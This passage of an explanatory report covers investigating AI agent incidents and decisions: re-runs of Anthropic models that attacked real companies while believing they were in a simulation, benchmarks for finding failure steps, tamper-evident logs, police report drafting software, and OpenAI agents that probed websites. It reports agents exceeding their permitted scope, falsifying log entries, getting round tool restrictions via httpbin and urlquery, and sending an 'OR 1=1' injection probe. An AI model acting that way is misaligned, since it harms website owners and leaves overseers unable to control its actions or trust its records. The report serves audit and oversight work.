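The layout's estimated effect is the difference between the two rates, 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. With this many runs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the layout almost certainly has an effect.

This finding is about rates, and the woman was refused only once, but applying it to her case is fairly safe. If the sample reflects the true rates, at most two of the 30 errors would also have happened with the better layout, so at least 28 of them, or 93 per cent, depended on the layout. The inference would be much less safe if the rates were 30 and 20 per cent. The layout would still matter, but as few as a third of the errors might depend on it.

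### Re-running Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic used this method on three of the four break-ins. It cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited the evidence or inserted a message, and let the original model continue. Another AI model then judged whether the original model still took the harmful action. When the continuation ran for several steps, a Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls so that the original model would not attack the real company again.

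The clearest results concern Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. In its trace, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic tested two predictions that follow if this was why the model attacked. More evidence that the company was real should make no difference, and evidence that the model had no permission should stop it.

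| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data or scanning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

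The re-runs therefore support the trace. Anthropic does not give the number of runs behind these figures, but the percentages all fit 48 runs per row. If there were 48, the banner reduced the number of runs with any action against the company from 33 to 11, far more than chance would explain. The registration record reduced it only from 33 to 32. But with 48 runs, the record's true effect could range from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so the evidence that it made no difference is fairly weak.

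The re-runs of Mythos 5 contradicted its trace, in which the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In the re-runs, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged in its trace that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 per cent.

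Whether the situation was real still mattered to Mythos 5. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to uploading the package in every re-run, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. Mythos 5 apparently needed to be nearly certain that it was causing real harm before it would stop, whereas a careful person would have stopped at a reasonable suspicion.

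Anthropic also compared how Mythos 5 interpreted each piece of evidence in and out of context. Separate copies of the model, shown one tool result at a time, judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the trace clearly showed the model treating evidence as real in only 1 per cent of actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, so something during the run was leading it to the opposite conclusion.

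The model probably kept going partly because of the momentum of its own earlier turns. Anthropic re-ran the task with an added reminder that only the systems named in it were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A deployer could therefore repeat the limits throughout a long run instead of stating them only at the start.

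Anthropic's internal research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three because it called off its attack when it recognised a real company's name. In re-runs from that moment, however, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one, and it always did when Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the company was real. The real name was therefore necessary for the model to stop but rarely enough on its own, and the original outcome looks partly like luck.

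How much luck was involved depends on how closely the model's decisions were linked, which the re-runs cannot show. If the model had a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. If continuing once made it likely to continue again, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### How far to trust the re-runs

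Inserting any text into a transcript can change the model's behaviour, whatever its meaning. When Anthropic inserted neutral text into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent with no inserted text. The difference may be due to chance, but it shows why an investigator needs a neutral version for comparison. This effect is far too small to explain the jump to 100 per cent.

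A model that starts in the middle of a transcript also inherits all its earlier actions, including the bad decisions. To avoid this, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates. In all the harmful runs, the model also thought, this time correctly, that its situation was fake in some way.

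Anthropic also paused the transcripts and questioned the models, much as a customer might ask a chatbot why it refused her claim. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the company's system. When then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note. Answers that change this much with the wording of the question can help investigators choose what to test, but they shouldn't be used to decide a dispute.

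Despite these experiments, Anthropic says it still trusts the traces and the models' answers most, because researchers have more experience in interpreting them. But the re-runs seem more trustworthy for establishing cause, since they exposed the company's July mistake, which came from reading traces. Traces are the better source of ideas about what might have happened, and reading them doesn't require re-running the model.

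### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An investigator has to choose where to start a re-run, which is difficult in a long transcript. In the Mythos 5 transcript, which had 1,881 actions, the model reached the real internet around action 30, settled on the malicious package before action 70 and published it around action 1,400. Any of these could reasonably count as the point where the run went wrong.

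*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In run 2207, that step is the request to multiply by 52. The letter and the approval were also wrong, but they followed from that request.

The researchers then built Who&When, a benchmark made from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human experts marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step. The researchers tested three ways of using language models to identify the agent and step: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2 per cent.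 Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems, built a related benchmark called TRAIL (2025). It contains 148 long records of agents' work in which experts marked 841 errors. A model has to find each error and classify it. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent.

Better methods soon raised the Who&When scores. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, published by West and colleagues later in 2025, has a model suggest a cause, propose a small correction and then predict whether the correction would have made the run succeed. This method found the right step in 47 per cent of logs from automatically built systems and 29 per cent of logs from hand-built systems, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for the method it was meant to improve on.

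Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what an investigator could achieve now. METR's AI readers could usually find the action behind a given message in the Hugging Face transcripts, but they made mistakes when they had to interpret what agents were doing. Finding a decisive error is also harder than finding the action behind a message, because the readers knew what text they were looking for. An investigator looking for a decisive error has to judge what would have happened if one step had been different, and the log contains no direct evidence of that.

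Reading and re-running are more useful together. An AI reader could pick out five suspicious steps from a log of 2,000. The investigator could then correct each one in turn, let the model continue 20 times from that point, and see which correction prevents the failure. For run 2207, the investigator would change 52 to 12 in the calculator call and check whether the system now recommends approval. Testing all five steps would take 100 partial runs, which is trivial for a rent claim but could require a lot of computing for an agent that works for a day at a time.

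Even a correct record of whether an AI agent succeeded or failed can suggest the wrong cause without the log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this argument about the tests developers use to compare agents. Most of these tests report only whether the agent passed, but an agent can pass by taking a shortcut, fail because of the software around it, or pass while doing something dangerous.

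The paper's example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles simulated customers' requests. One of its measures is how reliably an agent completes the same task five times in a row. By reading the logs, the researchers found that the published results understated the agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50 per cent. They also found kinds of failure that the pass rates had not revealed. A council that counted its system's wrong refusals without reading the logs could likewise underestimate its model, and replace it when the fault was in the scanning software.

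### Do human officials explain themselves any better?

People's reasons are also unreliable, so it may seem unfair to expect so much of a machine's. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. The study is much like the hint test, on which these shoppers would have scored close to zero.

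Courts and tribunals usually ask whether the reasons an official gave are lawful and fit the evidence, without trying to discover what the official was thinking. They can apply the same test to a letter that a machine wrote. But a model can't answer questions under oath or face consequences for lying, as an official can, so the employee who approved its recommendation, or the organisation that used it, has to answer instead.

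Many challenges don't depend on the model's reasons. The council owes the woman the same whether the model overlooked the word "monthly", misunderstood it or copied a habit from its training. Insisting on a full explanation first could hurt claimants by giving organisations an excuse to delay a correction.

The cause matters more to someone who has to prevent the next incident. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it misjudged its surroundings, clearer signs that the internet was real might have stopped it, but the re-runs show that they probably wouldn't have. The cause also matters in a discrimination claim, where whether a refusal was lawful can depend on what influenced it.

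In that situation, a model is easier to investigate than a person. If the woman suspects her foreign name counted against her, the council can run her claim 200 times with her name and 200 times with an English one, provided it has kept the inputs and still has access to release 4.1. It can't run this test on caseworker 18, who would remember the claim after the first attempt.

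## How can anyone tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

Re-running a claim under another name proves something only if the stored inputs are the ones the model received. So far, the reviewing officer has taken the record of run 2207 on trust. But the council wrote the record and stores it, and some of its contents, such as the nine-second approval, could embarrass the council. The officer has three things to check.

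| Property | Meaning | How the record of run 2207 might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it | Someone moves the time at which the caseworker opened the recommendation |
| Completeness | The record includes every relevant event | A second calculation gave £22,800, but the software didn't log it |
| Accuracy at capture | Each entry was true when the software wrote it | The software logs "payslip viewed" whenever a page loads, even if nobody looks |

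Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors already test whether the recorded events happened and, separately, whether the books include every event. Most technical protection for AI records deals only with whether a record has been altered.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

The usual protection is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it, so every hash depends on everything that came earlier. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes this as:

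hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a hash.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. To get an entry's code, we write its time as a number, add the previous entry's code, multiply by 7 and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no previous code, so we calculate 101,411 × 7 = 709,877 and keep 877. For the second, (877 + 113,240) × 7 = 798,819, so the code is 819.

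| Entry | Original time | Original code | Altered time | Correct code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes recommendation | 10:14:11 | 877 | 10:14:11 | 877 |
| Caseworker opens it | 11:32:40 | 819 | 11:14:35 | 184 |
| Caseworker approves it | 11:32:49 | 476 | 11:32:49 | 031 |

Suppose someone at the council changes the middle entry to make it look as if the caseworker spent 18 minutes on the claim. The code for that entry should now be 184, but the record still has 819, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the person also replaces 819 with 184, the third code no longer matches. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, because many different times give the same code. SHA-256 is meant to make finding a second text with the same hash impractical.)

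An operator who controls the whole file can hide a change by recomputing every code it affects. The new chain of 877, 184 and 031 is as valid as the old one. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key, because the operator can sign the new version too.

The remedy is for someone else to hold a copy of the record, or at least the latest hash. If the council had added one line to the refusal letter giving the hash, 476, the claimant could prove that a chain ending in 031 was fabricated later.

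An organisation can also send its latest hash to a public timestamping service, or publish it on a blockchain, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose. The hash protects entries only once it leaves the organisation, so a council that sends one at midnight each day could still rewrite that day's entries beforehand.

### What the protection costs

Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical tool call, but this figure is often a misleading guide to the delay that tamper-evidence adds. Nian and colleagues measured the added delay over 1,000 consecutive calls, and it was no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95 per cent of them. They list the work involved as extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and applying the organisation's policies. Most of this work is needed to decide whether the call should go ahead, and an organisation that only wanted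 a protected log could skip it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues give a better idea of how much overhead the chain itself adds. Their prototype took a median of 6 microseconds to record an event without a hash chain and 48 with one. The complete design needed 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log.

### What a valid chain can leave out

If someone deletes the last entry from the example, the remaining codes, 877 and 819, still match, so they don't reveal the deletion. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, and its log had the same weakness in a short test. The log revealed changes to an entry's model, time or tool, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

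An ordinary crash can have the same effect. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records the decision in a hash chain. In one version, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check. If one of those decisions had allowed a $450 refund, to use Shaw's example, an auditor would find no record of who authorised it and no sign that an entry was missing.

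The obvious fix is to save the entry before returning the decision. Shaw tried this in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision the service returned was in the chain. Waiting for the disk limited each customer organisation to about 58 decisions a second on the test laptop. That would be a problem for a large bank but not for a council with 100,000 claims a year.

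The council would also have to decide whether the agent should stop when the recorder fails, or carry on and leave a note that it acted without a recorded decision. For rent refusals it should stop, since a short delay does much less harm than a refusal nobody can check.

Saving the entry before the action creates a different problem, because the record lists permissions rather than actions. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had an entry but never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the agent's two-second deadline. An auditor who treated every entry as a completed action would count actions that never happened. The software needs to write another entry afterwards to show whether the action took place.

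Numbering the entries makes it possible to detect when one is missing from the middle of a record. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of agents, numbers the events on each monitored channel, so a missing entry 42 leaves a visible gap between 41 and 43. Numbering doesn't reveal actions taken through an unmonitored channel, because they never get a number.

### Entries that were false from the start

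A hash chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. *Hearsay* tested this by making an agent's scaffolding, which writes the record, falsify it during the run. The scaffolding left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. Its hash chain passed the check all 28 times, but a separate ledger that the scaffolding could not reach exposed all 28 falsifications.

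The researchers also found omissions they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, although each record looked complete and nobody had intended to deceive anyone.

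Reading records more carefully offers little protection against tampering. Researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them.

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Untouched records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

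Newer models may do better, but even an excellent reader can't detect a careful alteration from the log alone. Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in either case, so no method that reads only the log can tell which happened, no matter how well the operator signed and sealed it.

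### Keeping the recorder out of reach

METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, apparently as small tests. Agents also edited log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate system had recorded those transcripts.

The recorder should run where the agent and its tools cannot change it, but often it does not. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. *Hearsay* examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

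*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would at least identify the recorder. Any entry not written by the agent would have to name the component that wrote it. In high-risk systems, the software would also have to record authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent. These labels are useful, but a dishonest recorder can falsify them.

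Someone can still feed false information to a separate recorder, so the best check is to compare records held by different parties. For run 2207, the officer has several such records to choose from.

| Entry in the council's record | What to compare it with | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip text | The original payslip | The claimant or her employer |
| Request to the model and its reply | The supplier's stored copy, if there is one | The AI supplier |
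| Caseworker's approval | Sign-in records | The council's IT department |
| Refusal letter | Delivery records and the letter itself | The mail company and the claimant |

The comparison has to go both ways, because a letter with no matching run suggests the record is incomplete, and a run with no matching letter may mean the record includes something that never happened. *Hearsay* compared records and ledgers this way, with rules fixed before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The model supplier's own copies of all 708 exchanges with the model also matched the ledger exactly.

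Two records can check each other only to the extent that their sources are independent. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result then appeared in both the agent's record and the ledger of messages to and from the model. A log of the programs run on the machine, which included a code showing whether each had succeeded, exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the rent case, the IT department's sign-in records are better than nothing, but they are not fully independent because they also belong to the council.

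A mismatch between records also doesn't show what caused it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's signed log lists three emails from its agent, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

One mismatch can still disprove a sweeping claim. If the council says a caseworker approves every refusal, a single refusal letter with no matching entry in a complete log of approvals shows that the claim is false. To prove the claim, the council would need an independent list of all its refusal letters and an approval for each one.

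### Estimating how much is missing

Investigators can seldom compare everything, but they can use a random sample to estimate a record's coverage, the share of the relevant activity it captures. METR based such an estimate on its search for the sources of 100 random messages from the agents' board. It had found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90 per cent of it. The figures differ because having a transcript for an agent doesn't mean having the whole transcript. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. By a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity. (The more detailed breakdown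 in METR's appendix adds up to 101 messages, so one of its counts must be slightly wrong.)

A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. Even if METR had traced every message in it, up to about 3 per cent of the activity could be missing at 95 per cent confidence, because a sample of that size has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a 3 per cent gap entirely (0.97 to the power of 100). The true share could plausibly be 86 to 97 per cent if 93 messages were traced, and about 95 to nearly 100 per cent if 99 were. "Well over 95 per cent" is therefore a fair best estimate in the second case, but slightly more than can be established from the sample.

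A search can also miss things that are in the records. In an earlier and smaller set of transcripts, METR traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, which raised the estimate of the records' coverage from 20 to 40 per cent.

A sample also measures coverage only for the list it was drawn from. METR's messages all came from the main board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same server, but agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

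When every record of an agent's actions is incomplete, investigators can estimate how many actions are missing with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a log shows 80 actions, and the final state of a database shows traces of 50, of which 40 are also in the log. The log recorded 40 of those 50, or 80 per cent. If it recorded the same share of all actions, the agent took 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 actions. The two sources together show 90, so about ten are in neither.

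In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a version of this on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. On average, 6.8 per cent of a run's actions appeared in no log. The method's 95 per cent range included the true total in 269 of 277 runs, and its best estimate was typically off by about four actions in more than 300. Counting another 23 runs, which were excluded because of technical problems, as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent.

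The method needs sources that fail for different reasons. When Theodoro used only two logs interrupted by the same shutdowns, the range included the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the success rate fell to 19 per cent, though the ranges looked almost as precise as before. An agent that deliberately hid such actions could cause the same loss, so the method is much safer for estimating the effects of a faulty logging system than for ruling out a cover-up.

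## What goes wrong when records are missing or thin?

Someone who estimates that ten actions are missing from a log still doesn't know what those actions were. Whether anyone can find out depends largely on why they are missing. The record of the refused rent claim could fall short in six ways.

| Cause | What happens in the rent case | What the claimant can't show | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
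| Never captured | The software has no entry for opening the payslip | Whether the caseworker looked at it | The claimant, or a caseworker who did look |
| Deleted | The council erases the run before she appeals | How the system arrived at its income figure | The claimant |
| Held by another company | Only the AI supplier keeps the text that reached the model | Whether the scanning software dropped "monthly" | The claimant and the council |
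| Too thin | The log reads "11:33, case 4471, refused" | Why the system recommended refusal | The claimant, and everyone else with the same error |
| Not linked to the case | The supplier's log has the calculation but no case number | That the × 52 belongs to her claim | The claimant and the council |
| Withheld | The council has the record and won't release it | Anything in it, unless a court or regulator steps in | The claimant |

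Some of these gaps can still be filled. The supplier may hand over its copy, someone may match the stray calculation to the case by its time and amount, and a judge can order the council to release what it has. But nobody can add detail to a thin log afterwards or recover a step that no system recorded. Delay can also make a gap permanent, because the supplier keeps deleting records on schedule while the claimant and the council argue about access.

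Most gaps start with an engineer's decision made long before the dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a 2026 tutorial for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, lists several such decisions. Engineers choose whether to log a tool call's arguments or just the fact of the call, whether to keep logs for 30 days or 400, and whether to store a prompt or only its hash. They may also record only one request in a hundred to save money. In the rent scheme, such a sample would probably reveal the payslip error. If release 4.1 had made the mistake 3,000 times, the sample would contain about 30 examples. But the woman's own run would have only a 1 per cent chance of being included.

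A model essay in the tutorial takes a harsher view, calling an agent's log "the first draft of its operator's defense" because an organisation that logs the approver's name but not the time spent has chosen what it will later be able to prove. An imaginary tutor then criticises the essay and rightly rejects its suggestion of bad motives, since engineers mostly have debugging and cost in mind. But the gaps affect a claimant in the same way whatever the motive, so her lawyer should ask for the logging settings along with the log. The settings would show whether a missing entry means that nothing happened or that the software never records such events.

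### A police report with no first draft

Draft One, a program that writes police reports, has several of these gaps. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The program uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's camera into a written account. It leaves bracketed spaces for details the officer should add. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and pastes it into her report. The draft disappears when she closes the window.

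The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated the program in July 2025 using public records from police agencies and Axon's manuals. It found no record of which words in a finished report came from the software and which came from the officer, so the only source for this was the officer's memory. If the officer had generated the draft several times, nobody could tell whether the software had interpreted the audio differently each time.

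Axon had been open with its customers about not storing Draft One's original drafts. At a round-table discussion, a senior product manager said this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He added that they would not have to worry about extra copies. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types.

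EFF responds to the comparison by arguing that a typed report has one author and a Draft One report has two. That seems right, because an officer's earlier typed versions show how she changed her mind, while the software's draft records an account of events that she was given. The worry about extra copies is more reasonable, because a draft can contain private details and mistakes that an officer has properly removed. But a police force already keeps the recording, which reveals far more than the draft.

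Suppose an officer stops a car and finds a bag of stolen phones. (This case is invented, but it builds on a question EFF raised about how the software treats the word "yeah".) While the officer is talking, the driver says "yeah" several times to show he is listening. The final report states that he "admitted knowing about the bag". At the trial, the defence lawyer asks the officer whether the driver admitted this, and she says he didn't.

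If the first draft contained that sentence, the officer failed to notice the software's mistake, and the lawyer would have good reason to ask how many other drivers had "admitted" something in the same way. If the sentence wasn't in the draft, the officer added it herself, which is much more damaging to her credibility. Without the draft, the jury can't tell which happened. As EFF pointed out in December 2025, an officer whose testimony contradicts her report can say that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and the design makes that hard to disprove. An officer who says this honestly can't prove it either.

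The driver can still play the recording and argue that "yeah" was not a confession, so he could still win the case without the missing draft. But he loses one way to challenge the rest of the report, and that loss matters more for events the microphone missed. Generating a new draft from the old audio would be a poor substitute, because the software may have changed and could produce different wording even if it hasn't.

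He would probably get little help from the Constitution. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence deny a defendant due process only if they act in bad faith. An officer who closes a window in the ordinary way has hardly acted in bad faith. A lawyer could quote the remark about disclosure headaches to argue bad faith, but it came from Axon, not from the officer or her department.

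Police managers also lack information. In a guide to an older version of Draft One, Axon tells administrators that they can see when someone has used the program by generating an audit log for a user or a report. EFF found that the log showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. Administrators could not export a list of all the reports that involved Draft One, so a supervisor who wanted to count them might have to open hundreds of officers' logs one by one.

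An agency's ability to work around this depended on whether its reports mentioned the software. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report written with the software, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule and told EFF that they could not produce a list of these reports.

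Axon itself had better information. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports in August 2024, an Axon employee first advised them to go through each user's audit trail. Axon then told them it tracked these reports internally, and it exported the data for them. Axon had also told the Frederick police about a software fault that had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports on at least three occasions. Without the drafts, a supervisor has only a signature to go on and can't look for unread reports by finding ones that match their drafts almost word for word.

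### What California now requires

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with most of this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, any police report that AI wrote in full or in part must include a notice of this and the program's name, on each page or in the body of the text. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

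The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the draft. Tying the draft to the report avoids a fixed retention period that runs out before anyone complains. In the case of the stolen phones, the defence lawyer could compare the draft with the report.

The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This rule removes one of the better reasons for destroying drafts, which is that a lawyer might otherwise read the software's mistake to the jury as if the officer had said it.

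Police organisations opposed the bill. The president of PORAC, a police union and lobbying group, said the original version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created "broad liability" by making them keep every draft, according to the Californian public radio station KVPR (2025). He considered the final version an improvement. The director of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill, arguing in a California Senate press release that police accounts too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors.

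The law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, which it defines as the initial text that AI produced alone. This was a sensible compromise on cost, but it can hide text that the AI wrote later. If an officer dislikes the first draft, generates a second and signs that one with hardly a change, anyone who compares the saved draft with the report will credit the officer with every sentence that first appeared in the second draft. Saving each draft that the software generates, but not the officer's edits in between, would fix this at almost no cost.

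The audit trail doesn't have to include the model version, either. If an update made the software worse at understanding accents, an agency could comply fully and still have trouble working out which reports to check.

After the signing, EFF noted that police using Draft One would have to get Axon to change it, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. A 2025 Utah law requires a disclaimer and a check by the officer but, according to EFF, doesn't require a copy of the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have gone further and refused to accept any report written with AI.

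### Investigating OpenAI's agents from public traces

A police force could decide to keep its drafts, but outside investigators of a runaway agent have to work with whatever the agent happened to leave on other people's websites.

In September 2026, two groups searched such traces for agents linked to OpenAI. A team from Transluce and other organisations identified about 30,000 scans on the web-scanning service urlquery that may have come from agents (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining activity between March and September, using only public data, and published its results on 1 October (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*).

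The agents had apparently started with ordinary research, looking for prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), trade figures from a UN body and data on American universities. When their own tools couldn't retrieve something, they made a substitute for a web browser from two free services, httpbin and urlquery. An agent wrote a small program and put it in a link to httpbin, a site for software testers that can return whatever a link contains as a web page. It then submitted the link to urlquery, whose browser loaded the page and ran the program. The program fetched the data and copied it into the page's title, which the agent could read in urlquery's public report.

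Everyone else could too, which is why parts of the investigation are so detailed. One program had downloaded a workbook from what Majid and colleagues understand to be AIHW's pre-production system, a copy of a website where staff test changes. It opened the seventh worksheet, calculated averages of twelve values and displayed them after the word "DONE". The investigators could name the file and establish that its contents were public.

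Other traces show an attempt but not its result. On 17 June, someone sent the US Department of Education's civil rights database a request ending in "State_Id=1 OR 1=1". Without "OR 1=1", the request would return the records for state number 1. Because 1 always equals 1, a badly protected database might treat the addition as an instruction to return every state's records. A Portuguese web archive preserved the request, but Majid and colleagues found no proof that it had worked. A second Transluce-led report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes the attempt as a failure. Agents also looked for exposed configuration files on a climate data site, again with no sign of success.

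Majid and colleagues report that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. For example, the agents had tried to open accounts with scanning services and disposable email providers. A disposable mailbox normally deletes its messages after a short time, and a public report would not show what an agent did inside a private account.

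| Open question | What the public traces show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents obtain sensitive data? | Only public data, but with records missing | The websites' server logs and OpenAI's transcripts |
| Did OpenAI run all of them? | A link for at least some of the activity | OpenAI's list of runs |
| What was their task? | Searches that look like research, possibly part of a test | The instructions they received |
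| Did they hide their tracks on purpose? | Methods that left few records but also got round restrictions | Reasoning traces, read with caution |

The last question attracted attention because an Asymmetric co-founder told the *Financial Times* that the agents might have deliberately covered their tracks. She called this a possibility, and no public evidence confirms it. An agent that uses a disposable mailbox because it needs an address to register leaves the same gap in the records as one that uses it to hide.

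News coverage of the findings was less careful than the report. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, writes that agents "accessed data from 55 targeted websites", including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She was describing an earlier post of initial findings. The full report lists both organisations among the sites that the agents had probed. The difference between a probe and an intrusion matters a great deal to a hospital, although "accessed" can also mean reading a public page. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was investigating, and that much of the activity was routine research using public information.

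OpenAI's reply may be true of most of what the two groups found, but their scans missed the most serious event. Neither group found non-public data in the public traces, yet *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an Australian government disclosure that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government information. According to Smalley, OpenAI learned of that intrusion, into the Medicare health programme, in mid-August but said nothing publicly until Australia's prime minister told reporters in September.

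An organisation on the list of targets should save its own server logs at once. They may be the only evidence outside OpenAI of what an agent received, and many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks.

### Who loses when the evidence is gone

A court still has to decide a dispute when the evidence that would settle it no longer exists. The person making a claim usually has to prove it, so missing records favour the organisation that failed to keep them.

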